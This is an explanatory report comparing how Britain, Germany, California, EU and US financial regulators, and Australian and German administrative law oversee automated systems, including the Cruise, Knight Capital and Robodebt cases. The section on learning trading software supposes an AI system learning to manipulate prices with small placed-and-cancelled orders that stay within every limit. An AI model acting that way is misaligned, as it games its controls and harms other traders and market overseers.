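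Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, promised Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the safety of these services would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". But when the government brought Part 5 of the legislation into force, it left out section 84, which provides civil sanctions for breaching the permit scheme, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The pilots have therefore begun without one of the scheme's main means of enforcement.

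The new allocation of blame also does not yet cover the pilot schemes. Until the user-in-charge provisions start, a safety driver in a pilot vehicle should expect to count as a driver under ordinary criminal law.

### Germany keeps a person on call

Germany legislated three years earlier, in 2021. Its law covers Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves in defined conditions and bring themselves to a safe stop if something goes wrong. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the law.

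In Germany, a Level 4 vehicle needs an operating permit and may operate only in an approved operating area, a specified stretch of public road space. The responsible authority in each federal state approves these areas. The law does not prescribe what an area must look like, because legislators wanted to allow many kinds, but a 2024 guide recommends criteria for assessing them. The arrangement suits a shuttle bus on a fixed route better than a private car used for long trips. The original bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, included the assumption that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

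The law requires a "technical supervisor" in place of a driver, and this must be a natural person. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch it constantly. If a removal van blocks the lane and the only way past is to cross a solid line, the car may not cross it on its own. It stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights, which the law calls a minimal-risk condition. It then sends the supervisor data about the scene and suggests a manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves, the car drives round the van.

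This is escalation followed by prior approval. Unusually, the car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. If a supervisor misreads a camera image and sends the car towards a cyclist, the car should therefore stay where it is. The radio link must be secure, and if the connection fails or an intruder gets into it, the car must stop safely by itself.

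These safeguards protect only against problems the car detects. If the software mistakes a red light for a green one, nothing prompts the car to contact anybody, and a supervisor who isn't watching has no reason to intervene. California's nearest equivalent to the supervisor is the "remote assistant", who may advise a vehicle or give it a new goal, but only a "remote driver" may steer or brake it. Germany allows remote driving under a separate 2025 regulation.

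The German law also requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the business that runs it, to maintain the vehicle and check it daily before departure. A fuller inspection is required every 90 days. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital-industry association Bitkom calls this fixed interval disproportionate because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously and already undergo other inspections. It also considers the compulsory test drive unnecessary. The 90-day interval may well be arbitrary, but self-diagnosis is a weak substitute for an outside check, since the car's own tests might miss a camera that has slipped slightly out of alignment.

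The German scheme is largely untested in ordinary service. As of 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, and companies were running such vehicles only under trial permits. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen hoped to launch driverless taxis that year. Studies and companies mostly attribute the slow rollout to the lack of common international rules and technical standards, which makes it hard to build a vehicle for sale beyond Germany. European approval for whole models is also limited to small series of 1,500 vehicles a year.

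The German carmakers Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for systems that let drivers look away from the road in some motorway traffic but still require somebody in the driver's seat. Both dropped the systems from their new models in early 2026, citing high costs and low demand. If demand is also low in Britain, the user-in-charge rules may matter less than the rules for vehicles with nobody in charge.

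### California makes companies earn each permit

California issues permits to the manufacturer, a term that includes a company that fits self-driving equipment to someone else's car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised its rules in April 2026 and announced the changes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

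California's first permit allows testing with a driver in the seat, who supervises the vehicle and can take over immediately. The second allows testing without a driver, and the third, for deployment, allows general use by the public. At each testing stage, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, which California has only just begun to allow. Utah reduces physicians' supervision of prescription renewals in similar stages, but California took this approach first.

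A test of 50,000 miles, like a few hundred supervised cases in a clinic, is weak evidence about rare events. A company whose vehicles completed the test without a serious crash could not rule out a true rate of about one every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a typical American driver would have a serious crash every year or two.

The "safety case" therefore has to supply much of the proof. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The company must describe how it tests for known dangers and for ones it has not yet identified. It must also explain how it manages risk through the life of the product, how it investigates incidents, and how long messages take to travel between a car and its remote assistant. A safety case is more demanding than a human driving test, but the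 company writes it about itself, so its value depends on how hard the DMV questions it.

Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if the company receives no fare or other compensation. The DMV decides whether a vehicle may be on the road, but to charge passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired transport.

The 2026 rules also address problems that had annoyed California's cities for years. A company must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. If an emergency official marks an area as closed, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. These duties have no close equivalent for ordinary drivers, because a firefighter can speak to them directly.

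### A red light in each jurisdiction

Suppose a driverless taxi with nobody in the front seat runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg, and that the full British and German schemes apply to the taxi.

In Britain, a driverless car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence had an individual been in control. The Act assumes that nothing can be proved about this hypothetical driver's state of mind, but running a red light still counts because the offence doesn't require intention. The minister could fine the self-driving entity and order it to take steps to prevent similar infractions. Regulations will set the maximum fine and may link it to turnover. The entity avoids these penalties if the infraction was wholly caused by the operator's failure to meet the requirements that apply to operators, in which case the minister could penalise the operator.

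In Germany, there is no driver to fine. The supervisor would be at fault only for neglecting the duties of the role, and has done nothing wrong if the car never reported a problem. The keeper might be at fault for skipping maintenance. But if everyone did their job and the software erred, it is hard to see whom the state could punish for the red-light violation itself. German law puts less emphasis than British law on penalising the infraction, and relies more on approval beforehand and compensation afterwards.

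Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to give the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, attaches no fine to these notices, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls them tickets. A notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened. The notice matters to the manufacturer mainly because the DMV might act on it.

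Compensation is simplest in Germany. The keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even without fault, and a failure of the automation does not normally excuse the keeper. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, up to €10 million for personal injury, double the ordinary limit. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this often takes a long time or fails, because software errors are difficult to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. It is sensible that the insurer bears this burden instead of the pedestrian.

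Britain reaches a similar result through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then pursue whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also lets the minister order the self-driving entity to put right loss or damage suffered by road users, including by paying them. Road users can recover such a payment as a debt.

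An injured pedestrian in California must rely mainly on ordinary injury law and may need to prove negligence or a product defect. Manufacturers must carry $5 million of insurance for testing, according to LegalFina's *Section § 38750*. This insurance makes it likely that a successful claim can be paid, but it doesn't make the claim easier to win.

Britain has the most direct legal route from a vehicle running a red light to action against the company's authorisation. After a single infraction, the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent, and can suspend it temporarily while investigating a suspected infraction. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so one infraction could legally stop them all. Using the power this way after every red light violation would soon leave no driverless cars on the road, and the Act requires only an acceptably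 low risk of infractions. The power makes more sense for an error that is dangerous and likely to recur.

In California, a company that receives a police notice of noncompliance for one of its driverless vehicles must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car posed a danger to others. The DMV sets these deadlines in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), and a company that misses them risks its permit. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix, according to a department statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

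In Germany, the authority that approved the vehicle and the one that approved its operating area would each have to reconsider its decision. Misreading an ordinary traffic light is the vehicle's fault, but if the car failed at one badly designed junction, removing that junction from the operating area might be enough.

### The suspension of Cruise

California has already had to withdraw permission from a large operator, Cruise, which belonged to General Motors and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge fares across the city at all hours. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her, then stopped.

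The car then tried to pull over to the kerb because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor bump, but the woman was under the car. The manoeuvre, a safeguard meant to reduce danger, dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse. A careful human driver would have known that a person had just disappeared beneath the bonnet and would have stayed put.

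The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed it video that ended with the first stop, and the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account, saying it had shown officials the full video.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the DMV in effect sent it back to the first stage. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's passenger permits the same day.

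Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video at meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interfered and the employees had not described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators. Even on this account, officials deciding whether the cars were safe had to learn about the dragging, the most important fact, from a video that did not always play properly.

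Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. The company later agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over its reporting. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

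These fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with what the company lost by being off the road. General Motors gave commercial reasons for closing the business, including the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But the suspension stopped every driverless Cruise car in California at once. This was appropriate because the cars all ran the same software, so suspending just one, as a regulator would ban one bad human driver, would have left the same fault in the rest of the fleet.

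The suspension also came three weeks after the collision, and the cars kept carrying passengers for most of that time. The delay was partly because the regulator relied on the company for evidence. British law would make withholding such information a crime once the relevant provisions start, and a named individual could go to prison. The longer 14-year maximum would not obviously apply to a case like Cruise's, because it requires an injury that the missing information could have warned of, and Cruise withheld the information after the injury. It might apply if a second pedestrian were dragged in the same way while the company was still withholding the information.

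California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company without fully suspending it, by limiting its fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may operate. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to ask the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. A formal power is better, since the next company might refuse. However, under the rules on police notices, the DMV still depends on manufacturers to send it the evidence against them.

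## Automated trading

Trading software usually can't stop and ask a human what to do, the way a driverless car can when it meets an obstacle. The price it is responding to may last only a fraction of a second, so no person could meaningfully approve each order. Financial regulators therefore license the firm, require it to limit what the software can send to the market, and require a way to stop the software when something goes wrong.

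The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is the EU's financial markets regulator. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. A program that only suggests trades for a human to place falls outside the definition. But a firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader click to approve an order the computer composed. ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today.

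### What the regulator approves in advance

The main duties of firms that trade by algorithm are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment firms and markets. An investment firm needs authorisation from a national regulator, which is an operator licence like Garfield's. If it trades by algorithm, it must also notify its own regulator and the regulator of each exchange where it trades as a member, but it doesn't need permission for any particular algorithm.

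The regulator can ask at any time for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, risk controls and tests, but the software may already have been trading for months when it does. Some traders need no authorisation under MiFID II but must still follow its rules on algorithmic trading if they are members of an exchange.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard usually called RTS 6 that has applied since January 2018. The UK has its own version in domestic law, according to *MiFID RTS 6* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British trading firms.

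RTS 6 specifies which controls firms must have but lets them choose most of the numbers. Every firm must set a maximum order value, but one may choose €100,000 and another €10 million. This makes sense because an order that is routine in government bonds could overwhelm the market in a small company's shares. A trading firm also tends to be the first to suffer from its own mistakes, whereas mistakes by a company that renews prescriptions fall first on patients. But the trading firm has less reason to worry about other people's losses, or about losses larger than its own capital.

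### Before an algorithm trades

Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, such as one that splits large share orders into small ones, it must test the algorithm away from its live trading systems. The tests should show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, still works when markets are under stress, and can be switched off if necessary. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems.

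A person chosen by senior management then has to authorise the launch and any substantial update. For each such update, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A human therefore approves the software in advance, but not its orders. Requiring approval for updates also addresses a gap in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which doesn't require physicians to resume prior approval after the software changes.

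The firm must also set limits in advance on how many securities the algorithm will trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many exchanges it will use. The European Commission wants these limits to be cautious at first, with closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange.

### Limits, monitoring and the kill function

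Once the algorithm is running, every order has to pass automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. RTS 6 requires four limits on orders:

- **Price collars** block or cancel orders priced outside a set range.
- **Maximum order values** block orders worth too much money.
- **Maximum order volumes** block orders for too many shares or other units.
- **Message limits** cap how many times the firm can submit, change or cancel orders.

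A separate throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

These are the kind of limits Desai and Riedl had in mind when they described a payment system that rejects anything over $500. A firm can still send an order its own checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk-management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Human approval is practical here because blocked orders should be rare.

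RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of the algorithm, and risk staff who don't report to that trader, to watch the trading as it happens. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. An algorithm can do a lot of damage in that time, so the automatic limits have to act first.

The "kill functionality" lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. The kill functionality can't reverse completed trades. Cancelling orders also doesn't by itself stop the algorithm from sending new ones, so RTS 6 separately requires the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

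Every year, the firm must assess its own algorithms, controls and compliance. It must also show that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies it finds. RTS 6 doesn't require the firm to send the report to the regulator, so the regulator has to request it.

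### The American rule on market access

The United States puts the main duty on the broker, because most investors can reach an exchange only through one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that appear to be duplicates.

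The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. If a hedge fund's algorithm goes wrong, the fund can't raise its own limit to keep it running. RTS 6 has a similar rule for firms that let clients send orders through their systems. Only the firm may set or change the limits on those orders, even if the client has controls of its own.

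The broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply with the rule. This gives a named person a reason to question those controls, but the certificate is only as reliable as the review it is based on.

The United States also requires a practitioner licence for some of the people who build the software. Since 2017, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, has required brokers' employees to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work from day to day. Because these employees are registered, FINRA can bar them. RTS 6 has no equivalent register and instead requires firms to employ staff with the right skills, train them and evaluate them regularly.

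### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares, and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought them all. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

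In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, or on–off setting, that had once activated it. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to Knight's eight servers in stages but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

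At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when a parent order was complete. In about 45 minutes, it sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

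Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. The orders also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

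Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its systems. SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The payment was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a much stronger warning to other firms than the penalty. By the time of the settlement, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

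### Which control would have stopped it

The failure would have been easiest to prevent in the last days of July, when a second technician comparing the eight servers would probably have found the missing code before any orders went out. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted it. Retesting Power Peg in 2005, or deleting it, could also have prevented the failure. An alert to the right person at 8:01 would have left nearly an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened.

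After 9:30, the best control would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and SMARS had already bought 1,000, the next child order was wrong whatever its price or size. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

Limits on individual orders would have helped much less. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a maximum order size would probably have let most of them through. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included these 212. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders as well as each one, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

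A limit on the firm's total position would have been a good second defence. Many of the unwanted shares ended up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account went over it. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that pace, even a much looser automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. If the loss had been proportional to the position, it would have been about $7 million.

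A kill function would have come next, and it would have helped more the sooner somebody used it. Cancelling the open orders would have done little while SMARS kept sending new ones, so Knight would also have had to disconnect SMARS from the market. If staff had done this after five minutes, they might have avoided about eight-ninths of the trades. But they had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and their main monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

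A registration exam for algorithm designers would probably not have prevented the failure. A technician made the immediate mistake while copying files, and it isn't obvious that FINRA's later rule would cover that job.

Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, which had begun to apply in July 2011. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't look more broadly at how to stop erroneous orders. In his March 2012 certificate, the chief executive stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he hadn't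 noticed.

The American rule therefore required roughly the right protections, but Knight misjudged whether it had them, and no regulator caught the mistake in time. Europe's yearly self-assessment has the same weakness, although RTS 6 is more specific. It requires an automatic stop after too many repetitions and a review of material changes by a named person.

### What supervisors have found since

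Recent reviews suggest most firms now have the basic controls. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined how firms used pre-trade limits, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the limits into their trading, but ESMA found their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

In response, ESMA distinguished two kinds of limit. A "hard block" stops an order, and a trader must not be able to override it or get round it by splitting the order. A "soft block" warns the trader that an order is nearing a limit, and the trader can dismiss it. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones. ESMA also suggests that dismissing a warning should take an active step, such as re-entering the order, presumably because people get used to clicking warnings away. ESMA's guidance isn't binding, though national regulators may use it in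 inspections.

British firms did fairly well in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than in the FCA's previous review, in 2018. The firms also introduced new algorithms cautiously, often starting with small pilot trades.

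The weaknesses were mostly in the work that depends on people. Some firms had left whole parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. Others had outdated policies on testing and launching algorithms, or compliance staff who didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulation tests, and some didn't understand well how the seller had developed the software. Ten firms are too few to give a reliable picture of the whole industry, but much the same failings left Knight exposed.

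The FCA's follow-up was light. It required formal attestations of progress from two of the ten firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request. By September 2025 the FCA had made no further data requests, although the review had been public for only about a month.

American supervisors had found similar problems a few years earlier. FINRA's *Market Access*, from 2021, criticised brokers that had set unsuitable capital limits or used outside companies' controls without understanding how they worked. Some brokers weren't sure what their own limits were, so they could hardly have had "direct and exclusive control" of them.

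### Trading software that learns

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 has specific rules for AI. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA applied the existing rules to firms that use techniques such as neural networks and generative AI to decide what to trade. These systems often pass their decisions to conventional trading algorithms with no human in between. ESMA wants firms to account for this when they set their limits, and to consider whether the system might respond differently to the same information on different occasions.

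Testing is harder when the software keeps changing. A model that is retrained every night might change little each time but, after six months, trade quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA warns firms about this gradual drift and lists retraining among the changes after which they should consider testing again. It is unclear how much retesting would be enough. Running the full set of tests every morning may be impractical, so a firm would need to decide in advance how much the model's behaviour can change before it requires a new test and sign-off, and then measure that change.

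ESMA also argues that these systems should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work. That will be difficult for some firms, because the FCA found compliance staff who struggled with the algorithms already in use. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, since it doesn't treat AI trading as a high-risk use, but this could change because the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

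The move to AI should weaken pre-trade limits less than it weakens testing. A maximum order value works the same way whether the order comes from a neural network or a fixed rule, and nobody has to understand the model to enforce it. But the limits catch only orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced. A learning system might learn to move a price in its favour by placing small orders and then cancelling them, which could amount to market manipulation even though every order is within the limits. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts may not arrive until the next trading day. At some firms the FCA reviewed, a few employees had to investigate a large volume of these alerts.

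## Government decisions made by computer

A company may generally do anything the law doesn't forbid, but a government department needs legal authority for each decision it makes about a citizen. The law normally gives that authority to an official by title. In Australia, the Commissioner of Taxation may cancel interest on late tax. The Commissioner can't read every request, so deputy commissioners hold the power by delegation, and authorised staff use it in their names. Each step has a legal basis, and a person ultimately looks at the case.

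When a program makes a decision that the law assigns to an official, a citizen can argue that nobody with the legal power to decide did so. Australia addresses this by treating the program's output as the official's own decision. Germany permits full automation only where the official would have had no discretion. Canada's government has set itself rules that become stricter as the stakes rise.

### Treating a computer's decision as an official's

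Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, arrange to use computer programs "under the Secretary's control" for any decision the secretary can make under social security law. The section treats the program's decision as the secretary's. Lawyers call this a deeming provision because the statute declares something to be true for legal purposes, whether or not it is true in fact.

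Other Australian statutes use similar words. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, as published by AustLII, lets either the minister or the secretary arrange for programs to take "administrative action", but the secretary controls the programs in both cases. British social security law similarly lets a computer make a benefit decision if an authorised official is responsible for operating it.

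Section 6A covers any decision under social security law, whether it calls for judgement or simple arithmetic. It doesn't require testing or human review. The only condition is control by the secretary, and the section doesn't specify how much control is enough.

### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

The best-known Australian case on whether a decision needs a human mind is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a tax office letter. No deeming provision applied. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

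Ian Celantano, an authorised officer, discussed the request with Pintarich and the accountant. He then keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December 2014, carried a deputy commissioner's name. In it, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that it said included interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax.

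Celantano hadn't read the letter before it went out. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the request about interest was still undecided, and he couldn't explain how the sentence on interest had got in. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the tax office later said he couldn't have customised the wording or the interest calculation in the system.

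Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him it had sent the letter by mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, Pintarich argued that this later decision was invalid because the tax office had already used its power by sending the letter. Both sides accepted that he would win if the letter was a decision.

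He lost his appeal two to one. All three judges read the letter as he had, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was such a sign, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that people might find the result unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen very often.

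Justice Kerr would have ruled for Pintarich because Celantano had the authority to decide, he was doing his normal job, and nothing in the letter would have made a reader suspect a mistake. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, and signs and sends it without checking. He thought the tax office should be no freer to disown the letter produced from a template than the dictated one. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used machines to make decisions in bulk.

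The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Tax Institute's writer found the legal point intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. Pintarich had also tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office couldn't go back on a promise he had relied on. The appeal judges refused to let him add these arguments because he had raised them too late.

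Kerr's comparison is hard to answer. Oddly, under the majority's test, the less thought an official gives to a letter, the more easily the department can disown it. The test could also help citizens, since a person who receives an automated demand might reply that nobody decided to make it. But the majority described their test as a general one that might not apply to every issue, and the case wasn't about a system designed to decide requests. Even a deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich, because a court could have found that the template had produced only a letter, not a decision.

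### How Robodebt calculated debts

A deeming provision, which treats a computer's decision as an official's, was available for Robodebt, Australia's worst failure of automated government. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period it covered, often a full year of 26 fortnights, and calculated a debt from the average.

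This was a problem because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit was $550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

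Her annual income of $26,000 averaged $1,000 a fortnight ($26,000 ÷ 26). On that figure, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, in each fortnight she claimed. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of $5,850, although she owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earned the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have had steady earnings.

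When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added $112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

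### Why a responsible official did not prevent it

Under section 6A, a program's decision could count as the secretary's, but the department still needed evidence that someone owed money. The law required it to use actual fortnightly income, and a yearly average didn't prove what someone had earned in any particular fortnight. The decision would have been just as unlawful if the secretary had calculated the average by hand.

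The Department of Social Services, headed by the secretary named in section 6A, was in charge of the legislation. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the government was counting on the savings from it. The Royal Commission found that lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but that the proposal put to Cabinet left this out. It also found that the secretary of Human Services did nothing of substance when she encountered information that exposed the illegality.

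Identifiable people were in charge of the scheme, and some of them had been warned, but they had no reason to stop. Nobody had to certify before launch that the method was lawful, and no outside body had to approve it. By comparison, the chief executive of an American broker must certify the firm's trading controls each year.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings and kept sending notices to everyone else. A person who appealed could win, but most people assumed the government had calculated the debts correctly. The government conceded the tribunal members' point only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court.

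The Royal Commission thought that removing humans from the process contributed greatly to the harm. That is fair, because staff had previously done more to check income with employers. But a human reviewer who followed the same averaging rule would have approved the same false debts.

The Commission recommended a single legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on the framework. Parliament has already passed a narrower reform. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of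 significant decisions they automate using personal information. These disclosures will help journalists and researchers more than someone who receives a debt notice, who is unlikely to look for an explanation in a privacy policy.

### Germany excludes discretion

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

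Discretion here means that the law lets the official choose what to do once the facts are settled, usually by using "may" instead of "must". A margin of judgement is latitude in assessing the facts themselves. An examiner who grades an oral exam has one, because a court will check whether the examiner followed the rules but won't regrade the answers. Registering a car normally involves neither. If the owner has insurance and the other documents are in order, the authority must register the car, and German law lets a computer do it.

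The argument for excluding discretionary decisions from automation is that a legislature grants discretion because it can't foresee every case. It wants somebody to consider the circumstances of, for example, a widow facing unusual hardship, but a program applies rules written before her case arose. The exclusion is also easy to apply, since a lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether discretion exists.

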